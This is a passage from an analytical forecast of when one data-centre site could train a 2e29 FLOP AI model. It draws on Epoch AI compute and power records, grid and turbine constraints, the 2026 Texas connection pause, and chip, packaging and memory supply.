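| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 3.5 million | Projected |
| January 2028 | Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 3.7 million | Projected |

The record grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. This rate comes from a line fitted to ten records, the last from May 2026, so it does not include Colossus 2. But the newest estimate for Colossus 2 is almost exactly on the line, which would have reached 1.46 million by the end of November.

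The line is fitted to only ten points. To test how much data errors could matter, Epoch AI randomly altered the capacities and dates 1,000 times, picking out the record holders and refitting the line each time. The resulting growth rates had a 5th percentile of 2.3 times a year and a 95th percentile of 5.1. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative. It covers errors in measuring past growth, but not the possibility that growth will speed up or slow down.

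Even the last of the ten points has changed. A later Epoch AI ranking, reprinted in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, does not include Prometheus among the five largest sites, although the fifth has only 584,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of November 2026, Prometheus was back on Epoch AI's list with 770,000 H100-equivalents.

The ranking also depends on the unit. For most of November 2026, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the largest site by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 as the largest by computing, with only 946 megawatts, because Amazon's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI then raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, so it now leads on both measures. According to Epoch AI, the record for power has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing.

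A larger site could be missing from the series. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%. But Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, and most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller ones. A larger undiscovered site in China also looks unlikely. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

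### What companies are building

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would bring the record roughly back to its trend. The fitted trend line reaches about 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, while Hyperion would have 3.7 million.

The projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, a different site from Google's in the same city, depends heavily on future chips. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) projects 3.5 million H100-equivalents on 1,133 megawatts. That is about 3,100 per megawatt, compared with 1,200 at Colossus 2, so the chips would have to do 2.6 times as much computing for the same power. In July 2026 the site had no working chips. The developer's known request for grid power, 616 megawatts, is enough only for the first of two phases.

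The gap before late 2027 may be shorter than Epoch AI expected, because Colossus 2 is growing. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, a Russian trade report, describes two extensions to the site, one on a former police training ground and one in a former tinned-meat warehouse. With these, Musk expects the site to have about 1.2 million chips by the end of 2026. At 2.5 H100s per chip, that would be 3 million H100-equivalents, a year ahead of Hyperion and twice the November estimate.

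His claims deserve some caution but are still useful. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that on 25 September he said 550,000 chips were working at Colossus 2, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate two months later was slightly higher. The same article notes that the new buildings are visible from above, but there is no proof yet that they contain chips.

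The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. If it can't observe when a building begins operating, it assumes 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for installing racks and networks, and longer if the cooling or power equipment is late.

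SpaceX builds data centres faster than anyone else. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that one new building at Colossus 2 took about five months and the extension on the police training ground should take four. The three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts. The firm puts the usual time at 8 to 12 months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. These figures are for one or two buildings at a time, so they cannot be compared with the 1 to 3.6 years that a gigawatt campus takes.

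For sites already under construction, projections a year ahead have been roughly right about size but several months too early. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Colossus 2 was due to reach that level in February and did so between April and June, about 15 months after land clearing began, although xAI had projected 12. At the end of November, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta still had only 676 and 636 megawatts of IT power, which is less than a gigawatt of facility power even at a PUE of 1.4. The expected completion of Fairwater Wisconsin has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI correctly predicted, however, that Colossus 2 would lead in 2026 with 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

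### The longer series

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures growth since 2019, whereas a trend that begins in August 2024 covers only the boom. It uses data on about 500 systems, each on a single campus, and fits a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Their performance grew 2.5 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year. The performance of company-owned systems grew 2.7 times a year.

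If the trend continues, the leading system in June 2030 will have the capacity of 20 million H100s, using about 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues measure performance at 16-bit precision. If later chips keep the H100's ratio between 8-bit and 16-bit speed, the system will also have a capacity of 20 million in the units of the worked example, about half of the 39 million needed. Growing 2.5 times a year, capacity would reach 39 million about nine months later, in early 2031.

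The extrapolation was too low in the short term. It gave 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026 and a million for June 2027, but Colossus 2 already had 1.1 million in June 2026. Although the trend includes years when government laboratories owned the largest systems and AI attracted much less investment, it is three times as long as Epoch AI's series and has many more points. It is therefore a better guide to growth after the boom than a line fitted to the boom years.

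### Dates for the worked example

At 30% utilisation, one H100-equivalent does 5.1e21 FLOP in 100 days. The 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in June 2026 would do 5.6e27 FLOP in the same time, about 1/35 of the 2e29 in the example. The next table applies different growth rates to that capacity, starting on 1 July 2026, and gives the dates for the example training run and for one a tenth as large.

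| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | 3.9 million H100s (2e28 FLOP) | 39 million H100s (2e29 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 times | Epoch AI, 95th percentile | April 2027 | September 2028 |
| 3.3 times | Epoch AI, fitted line | July 2027 | June 2029 |
| 2.5 times | Pilz and colleagues | November 2027 | May 2030 |
| 2.3 times | Epoch AI, 5th percentile | January 2028 | October 2030 |
| 2.2 times | Known projects up to January 2028 | January 2028 | December 2030 |

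The starting point matters little. Starting the calculation from 1.475 million at the end of November 2026 moves the dates under Epoch AI's three rates back by one to three months. A 1.3-fold error in the capacity of Colossus 2 would also shift the dates by less than three months if growth is 3.3 times a year. The growth rate and the amount of computing required matter far more. Halving the requirement, for instance by training for 200 days instead of 100, brings the date forward by one doubling time, which is five months at the fastest rate and ten at 2.3 times a year.

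It is very hard to believe that one site will hold 39 million H100-equivalents by September 2028. Such a site would be more than ten times the size of Hyperion, and a campus that has to be complete in under two years should already be visible from space. Epoch AI reviewed every known project that could plausibly set a record for the largest site and concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than its current trend through 2028. Growth of 5.1 times a year is therefore a poor assumption for the next two years, even though it is consistent with the data on past growth.

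Known projects imply much later dates. In the ranking that Kiplinger reprints, the largest site in 2030 is OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico, with 5.1 million H100-equivalents, followed by Stargate Shackelford in Texas with 4.6 million and Fairwater Wisconsin with 4.5 million. The New Mexico site could do 2.6e28 FLOP in 100 days and would need more than two years to complete the example run. Growth from 1.5 million in late 2026 to 5.1 million in 2030 is a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 a year. At that pace, no site would have 39 million before 2035 or 2036.

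A forecast based only on known projects is too pessimistic. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has begun and it has a significant chance of completion, which limits most of its coverage to the next two or three years. A campus that opens in 2030 could start construction in 2028, so there is nothing to photograph yet. The list is therefore strong evidence about 2028 but weak evidence about 2030.

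Dates between mid-2029 and early 2031 for a single site of this size depend on campuses where construction has not started. Hyperion alone, however, would be nearly large enough for a 2e28 run in early 2028, and could complete it if the run lasted about 105 days.

### Aschenbrenner's ladder

In 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest training cluster would use about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030. Enough time has passed to check part of this forecast.

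The forecast for 2026 was right, at least about the size of sites. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle both have more than a gigawatt of IT power. The forecast was a good one, given that the largest data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents when it was made.

The figure of 10 gigawatts for 2028 looks too high. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site planned for that year is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.3 gigawatts. The five largest planned sites in that ranking total 9.1 gigawatts. More efficient chips would narrow the gap in computing but not close it. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 10 gigawatts would run about 12 million H100-equivalents, three times what Hyperion should have in January 2028.

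SpaceX is the company most likely to prove this judgement wrong. It aims for about 13 gigawatts in 2027, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is possible. They count 3.6 gigawatts already under construction and have identified more than 9. But this capacity is spread over several sites, including SpaceX's rocket campus in Texas. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, all 13 gigawatts would run about 15 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what the worked example needs.

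No site being built comes near 100 gigawatts. All the sites in Epoch AI's database together have less than a sixth of that. Kiplinger describes a proposed campus in Utah, Stratos, that would use 9 gigawatts if fully built, more than the whole state uses now. Opposition and lawsuits have delayed the project's start, and its backers speak of an initial 1.5 gigawatts.

Aschenbrenner's figures grow tenfold every two years, or 3.2 times a year. The computing capacity of the largest site has grown at about that pace, but its power has grown more slowly because part of the growth in computing came from more efficient chips. A forecaster who applies one growth rate to the other quantity will be wrong by a factor of two within about two years.

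### Announced sites and shared sites

Forecasters often count announced capacity as if it were operating. ServerNews recounts that when Colossus 2 opened in January 2026, Musk spoke of one gigawatt, but satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that 239 megawatts of IT power were in use that month. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that it is still unclear how much of SpaceX's installed capacity around Memphis is operating. Fairwater Wisconsin had about 450,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and should have ten times as many when it is complete. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, treating the final figure as the current one would make a forecast almost two years too early.

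A training cluster can also be smaller than the site that houses it. Even where a fast network connects all the buildings, the owner may have rented out many of the chips. SpaceX, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. SpaceX intends to train models in one of the two new extensions and run inference in the other.

SemiAnalysis uses a broader definition of a site in a ranking described in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). It counts campuses as one AI supercomputer if fast links let them train a model together. Google's groups of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, take the top two places, and New Carlisle is fourth. A growth rate calculated from one of these rankings cannot be applied to a starting point from the other.

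For most sites, outsiders don't know what share of the chips each user controls. If a single run could use only half of Colossus 2, it could do 3.8e27 FLOP in 100 days instead of the 7.6e27 that the whole site can now do, and every date in the table for the worked example would be one doubling time later.

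## Electric power for one site

To convert the worked example's 39 million H100-equivalents into electric power, a forecaster multiplies them by the IT power each one needs. Chips will become more efficient before such a site opens, so the forecaster then reduces the result to account for several years of gains. Multiplying by PUE gives the facility power, which the owner has to get from the grid or generate on site.

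### Power per H100-equivalent

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the other processors and the network around it roughly double that, and that cooling and losses bring the total to about 1,700 watts. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so an H100-equivalent now needs much less power than an actual H100. The table shows IT power divided by computing capacity at several sites, using Epoch AI's latest figures for November 2026 and its power and computing records for the other dates.

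| Site | Date | IT power per H100-equivalent | IT power for 39 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | February 2025 | 1.39 kW | 54 GW |
| New Carlisle | November 2026 | 1.27 kW | 49 GW |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 0.84 kW | 33 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 0.81 kW | 32 GW |
| Hyperion | January 2028, projected | 0.45 kW | 18 GW |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027, projected | 0.32 kW | 13 GW |

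The worked example would need 33 gigawatts of IT power at the efficiency of Colossus 2. That efficiency has barely changed since the site opened, because efficiency stays nearly flat until an owner installs a new generation of chips.

In a forecast written with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26%. The move from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 implies an improvement of about 33% a year. Dividing the growth of the computing record (3.3 times a year) by that of the power record (2.3 times) gives 43%, but this is probably too high because both series start with a Google campus whose older chips needed almost 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

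| Efficiency gain per year | IT power, end of 2029 | IT power, end of 2030 | Facility power, end of 2030 (PUE 1.2 to 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 GW | 33 GW | 39 to 46 GW |
| 26% | 16 GW | 13 GW | 16 to 18 GW |
| 40% | 12 GW | 9 GW | 10 to 12 GW |

The projections for Hyperion and QTS Cedar Rapids imply faster progress than any of these rates. If the Cedar Rapids figure is right, chips available in late 2027 would reduce the power needed in the worked example to 13 gigawatts. However, the jump from Colossus 2 to Cedar Rapids is a poor basis for an annual rate because it reflects a single change of chip generation, and the owner has not yet installed the new chips.

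Another mistake is to count the switch to 8-bit arithmetic twice. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that a 2e29 FLOP run in 2030 would need 6 gigawatts. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of facility power. Without other changes, a run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts. The study divided this by 24, combining factors of 4 for more efficient chips, 2 for the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and 3 for longer training. The worked example already assumes 8-bit numbers, so a forecaster who halves its power to account for them will underestimate the power needed by half.

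The 6-gigawatt estimate is lower than the figures in the table mostly because it assumes a run of 216 days, three times as long as Llama's 72-day run. For a 100-day run, the 2024 method gives 12 gigawatts of facility power, or 16 if utilisation is 30% rather than the roughly 40% implied by Llama's figures. The two methods have different starting points, but both give roughly 10 to 18 gigawatts.

### The record for power at one site

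Between August 2024 and June 2026, the record for IT power at one site rose from 237 megawatts, at Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, to 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. Epoch AI fitted a line to the six records in that period and found that the record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months (90% confidence interval: 8 to 13 months). New Carlisle set two of the six records by exceeding its own previous record.

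Growth was slower before the boom. In January 2019 the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with 13 megawatts. The highest capacity then grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, to the 1,246 megawatts of Colossus 2 in November 2026.

Growth may also be about to slow. Epoch AI expects the record to reach 1,676 megawatts at Hyperion in January 2028, 1,925 at New Carlisle in March and 2,263 at Fairwater Wisconsin in May. Each figure is about half what the trend predicts for its date. A trend line with a break fits the past and projected records better than a single straight line, and after the break it grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five projected points.

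More efficient chips will also offset some of the power shortfall. Hyperion will have half the power expected from the trend, but about 70% of the computing capacity.

The record for power at a single site is rising, while the power needed for the worked example is falling as efficiency improves. Starting from Colossus 2 in November 2026, if the record grows by a factor of 2.3 a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, the record will match the power needed in September 2029, at about 13 gigawatts. If efficiency improves by 26% a year, that happens at the end of 2029, at 16 gigawatts. If the record grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the date is April 2031 at 7 gigawatts with the faster efficiency gain, or January 2032 at 10 gigawatts with the slower one. The power series therefore puts the worked example between late 2029 and early 2032, slightly later than the computing series does.

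### The Epoch AI and EPRI forecast

*Scaling Intelligence*, the forecast with EPRI, concludes that the largest training runs in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. It assumes that training computation grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Power demand grows more slowly because chips become more efficient and longer training runs spread the computation over more time.

The second effect, longer training runs, is fading. Runs used to get 26% to 50% longer each year, but many now exceed 100 days, and developers don't want to spend a year training a model whose methods will be out of date before it's finished. The forecast assumes runs will lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. If developers still keep increasing computation, they will need more chips running at once, and power will grow by up to 2.9 times a year. The low end of the forecast continues the historical growth of 2.2 times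 a year.

The worked example fits within the forecast range of 4 to 16 gigawatts on most assumptions, but this doesn't make the example likely. The forecast extrapolates demand without modelling in detail whether anyone could supply the power. According to the forecast, the upper end may not be feasible by 2030. The range is also for training runs, which a developer could spread over several sites. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI judged that 2 to 5 gigawatts would be feasible for one campus by 2030 and that more than 10 would be unlikely.

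### Why one place is harder to supply than a country

National electricity supply is not an obvious obstacle. A site that needs 12 gigawatts of facility power, towards the low end of the estimates for 2030, would use about 1% of the United States' generating capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts. According to the same forecast with EPRI, the country could plausibly have more than 50 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030.

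No single site, however, has ever used 12 gigawatts, which is more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Aluminium smelters, among the most power-intensive factories, each use about one gigawatt at most. The largest power station in the United States, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts. Nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest data-centre hub, shared about 5 gigawatts in 2024. One of the largest plans in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cover ten square miles and is due in 2030.

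To draw this much power from the grid, a developer first applies to the utility or grid operator, which studies whether the existing lines and power stations can carry the load. They usually can't without upgrades. The site needs new high-voltage lines and substations, whose transformers reduce the voltage to a level the buildings can use. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery can take years. According to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a transmission line takes about a decade.

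A long queue of other applicants can delay even a site with good connections. AEP Ohio, the utility around Columbus, at one point stopped connecting new data centres, partly because they are much faster to build than the power infrastructure they need.

A 12-gigawatt site would need several new transmission lines, and if they take a decade to build, they would not be ready until late 2036. The grid could therefore supply the site by 2030 only where most of the transmission already exists. The most likely places are old industrial sites and land near large power stations, but few have several gigawatts to spare. Epoch AI notes that long-term contracts probably already cover much of existing plants' output.

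### Ways round the grid

Owners who need power quickly install their own gas turbines. SpaceX put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved faster. According to neonvagabond.xyz, the pause at AEP Ohio threatened to delay Meta's Prometheus, and Meta got approval for a 400-megawatt gas plant beside the site, then soon raised the planned capacity to 700 megawatts. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that developers of the largest campuses proposed in the first half of 2026 still plan to generate all their power off the grid.

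The difficulty at larger scale is getting enough turbines. The three planned for Hyperion have a combined capacity of 2,260 megawatts, so a 12-gigawatt site would need 16 of that size, plus spares for repairs. The backlog for new turbines runs into the early 2030s. A developer without a place in the queue would have to buy someone else's place or use many smaller engines. Either way, the site would still need gas pipelines and air permits.

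**Solar power and batteries.** A typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits, grid studies and construction. A project that never connects to the grid can skip some of these steps. But solar panels on the ground produce perhaps a quarter of their rated output on average, so supplying 12 gigawatts around the clock would take about 48 gigawatts of panels. At two hectares per megawatt, they would cover nearly 1,000 square kilometres. A 14-hour night would require batteries that hold about 170 gigawatt-hours. Batteries are more practical as a supplement, to cover short interruptions or the hours when the grid is under most strain.

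Grid operators need enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand each year, and some of it stands idle the rest of the time. A data centre can use this idle capacity if it agrees to switch off during the peak hours, which is called curtailment. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to accept disconnection in an emergency.

A site that switches off for 100 hours a year loses only 1.1% of its computing time, though a 100-day training run would lose 4% if all 100 hours fell within it. Such curtailment can get a site connected to the grid sooner if the delay comes from a shortage of generating capacity, but not if a transmission line still has to be built.

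A data centre next to an existing nuclear plant can buy its output without waiting for a new power station. Amazon has a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a 2.5-gigawatt plant beside its campus in Pennsylvania. Two utilities tried to limit the contract to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. The whole plant could supply only about a fifth of the power a 12-gigawatt site needs. New reactors could supply more, but they take too long to build for a site that has to open by 2030.

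Under some proposals, the chips would go on satellites, where solar panels can stay in sunlight almost all the time without needing approval from utilities or neighbours. A system spread over thousands of satellites would hardly count as a single site, however. Sunlight in orbit provides about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so panels that convert 30% of it would have to cover 29 square kilometres to supply 12 gigawatts. Radiators would have to remove the same amount of heat without air or water. Nobody has put even a hundredth of this computing capacity into orbit, so estimates of its cost and lead time are speculative.

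### The Texas pause

Texas has more large AI data centres than any other state in Epoch AI's database, and until 2026 its government welcomed them. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects seeking to join the Texas grid and barred new connections until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. ERCOT also postponed a study to determine how much power the first group of applicants could have.

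Demand on the whole Texas grid had reached a record 91 gigawatts twelve days earlier (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Most of the connection requests will probably not lead to new data centres. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Developers can file several requests for one project, though the 2025 law now makes them disclose duplicates within Texas. Forecasters should therefore not treat a connection queue as a list of future data centres.

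National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order might not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects. This narrowed the possible exception, because sites with their own gas plants need air permits.

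Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and by the middle of the month the agency had ended the pause and resumed its usual permit reviews, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. One of the first permits appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

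More delays may follow, because Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January 2027 and has promised a moratorium of her own until legislators pass stricter rules. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later. Outsiders may learn little about individual sites from the audit. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and only six had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

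The pause did not stop sites that already had approval. According to Kern, Oracle had delivered six of Stargate Abilene's eight buildings by 10 September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November. Any effect on the largest sites will appear in campuses that would have opened in 2028 or later. New York has gone further, with a statewide moratorium.

### Whether developers can buy their way past the limit

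Recent evidence partly supports the conclusion of Epoch AI's 2024 study that power will limit training runs first. The power planned for 2028 sites is well below the trend, turbines are sold out for years, and two large states have restricted new data centres.

The same study also gives the main counterargument. It estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power AI chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that a developer could arrange a rapid expansion of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. If scarcity doubled the cost of that infrastructure, the combined cost of chips and power would rise by only 29%. A company that expects to earn a lot from the chips would rather pay the extra than leave them idle.

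Electricity costs little compared with building the data centre. Epoch AI estimates capital costs at Colossus 2 of $35.8 billion for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one continuously costs about $1,000 a year. Developers can therefore outbid almost any other user of electricity, and the gas plants at Colossus 2 and Prometheus suggest that they will pay more to get power sooner.

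The second view has so far been more accurate for sites of up to a few gigawatts. The largest site grew from 237 megawatts to 1,246 in a little over two years, even though utilities could not keep up. Hyperion should be nearly large enough for a 2e28 FLOP run on 1.7 gigawatts, and its owner has already found the power.

Above 10 gigawatts, money helps less because the obstacles are delivery dates and permission. A buyer can get turbines sooner by bidding high, but factories have to expand before many buyers can have 16 large turbines each. A developer also can't simply pay a state to lift a moratorium, though it can move to another state or country.

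Because the lead time is three to five years, a developer that wants 12 gigawatts at one site by the start of 2030 would have to commit by the start of 2027 at the latest. None of the campuses that Epoch AI tracks is planned to have even a quarter of that much IT power. Power is therefore likely to be the binding constraint in the worked example until at least 2030. A developer that commits in 2027 or 2028 could have enough power by 2031 or 2032, if it finds a place that will accept the power plants. A developer that trains for 300 days needs only a third as much power, about 4 gigawatts, and could have it sooner.

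## Chips and memory for one site

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. At that ratio, the 39 million H100-equivalents in the worked example would take 10 million chips, or 1.7 times Nvidia's output for the year. Even if a developer found enough power for the site, it would still need several manufacturers to supply it ahead of their other customers.

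### From wafer to rack

An AI chip is a package of several parts. Logic dies, which are pieces of silicon up to about 850 square millimetres in area, do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, holds the data. Both usually sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon whose dense wiring connects them. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation installed at Colossus 2, combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. A shortage of any of these parts delays production of the whole chip.

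**Leading-edge wafers.** Factories print logic dies on silicon discs called wafers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has the vast majority of the world's capacity for 3-nanometre chips. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 20 chip factories and packaging plants in development, and expects to more than double its capacity for newer 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

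New chip factories take years to bring into production. TSMC's second Arizona factory is built, but high-volume production there will not start until the third quarter of 2027. Terafab, a factory that Elon Musk is planning with Tesla and SpaceX, aims for volume production in the second half of 2028, though Musk admits that this date is very uncertain. TSMC is also wary of building too much. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim says that the company would go bankrupt if it built factories that were underused for lack of customers, so it does not take the largest requests from AI companies at face value.

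But AI companies can outbid other users for wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and computers. If the four designers doubled their use every year and total production stayed the same, they would need about 96% of it in 2028. Outbidding other users could postpone a wafer shortage by about three years, and new factories could postpone it further.

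**Advanced packaging.** CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) is TSMC's method of joining logic and memory on an interposer. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, so they can gain little more by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI found that CoWoS was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC's chief executive still called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

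Estimates of the planned expansion differ, perhaps because some are averages for a year and others refer to its end:

| Source | Capacity in 2026, wafers a month | Planned capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* | 106,000 | 227,000 in 2027 |
| AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026) | 130,000 at the end of the year | 260,000 by 2028 |
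| Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* | | At least 200,000 in 2027 |

Packaging capacity is quicker to add than wafer capacity, but the equipment alone now takes about eight months to arrive, up from three to six. Testing is slowing production too. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and that Rubin, the next generation, could take up to seven times as long.

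The research firm DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 26 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES puts total demand for CoWoS at about 180,000 wafers a month. That is roughly ten AI chips per wafer, so the 10 million chips in the worked example would use all of TSMC's CoWoS production for more than five months. They would probably take longer, because Nvidia's packages are larger than average and some of the wafers go to other products.

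Other companies can do some of the packaging. ASE and Amkor will package some of the server processors that would otherwise take up CoWoS capacity, and UDN reports that Amazon and Google plan to use Intel's packaging for some of their AI chips from 2027 and 2028.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. At eight stacks per chip, the site in the worked example would need 80 million stacks. Epoch AI calculated that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell.

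Manufacturers can make more HBM by using production lines that now make ordinary memory, but this makes phones and computers more expensive, as Heim predicted in Scientific American for 2027. He also says that memory companies lack clean-room space, the dust-free halls where they make chips, and that the few firms able to build such factories are fully booked. A new memory factory also takes years to build, so today's shortage could easily still exist when a site for the early 2030s has to order its chips.

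**Lithography machines** print the circuits on wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. These become a limit only when TSMC and the memory companies want to build factories faster than ASML can equip them. Chipmaking equipment in general shows signs of strain. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much as it had originally estimated, according to Tom's Hardware. But as long as AI chips can displace phone chips on existing machines, lithography is unlikely to be the first thing to stop a single site.

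**Networking parts.** Switches, cables and optical links connect the chips to each other. Nvidia and Broadcom are major suppliers. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so 10 million chips would fill about 139,000 racks. The network would have to connect all of them for a single training run. Networking made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the first three quarters of its 2026 financial year, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. Epoch AI lists wafers, packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks, and does not include networking.

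### How much computing the industry sells

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The worked example would need almost twice that at one site.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales mostly by dividing each company's revenue by the estimated price of its chips, because no public register of chip sales exists. Epoch AI checked this method against Nvidia's own count of sales outside China up to October 2025. Nvidia reported 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, compared with Epoch AI's estimates of 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The estimates are less reliable for other companies, especially Amazon. Most of the figures have a 90% confidence interval that spans about a factor of two.

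The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not contributed to Nvidia's revenue up to July 2026.

The supply of Google's chips, called TPUs, is growing faster. Broadcom, which produces them for Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that their combined computing capacity rose even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful. One quarter is too short to extrapolate from, but the jump shows that a new generation of chips can raise total capacity faster than the number of chips grows.

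### The share one site would take

The stock of chips tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, they will reach 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. Both figures fit other evidence. Nvidia's estimated 23 million would be about 70% of the 2026 total, a little above its usual share. The 26 million chips that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027 would have to average 3.2 H100-equivalents each to reach 83 million, which is between the 2.5 of recent TPUs and the 3.9 of Nvidia's 2026 chips.

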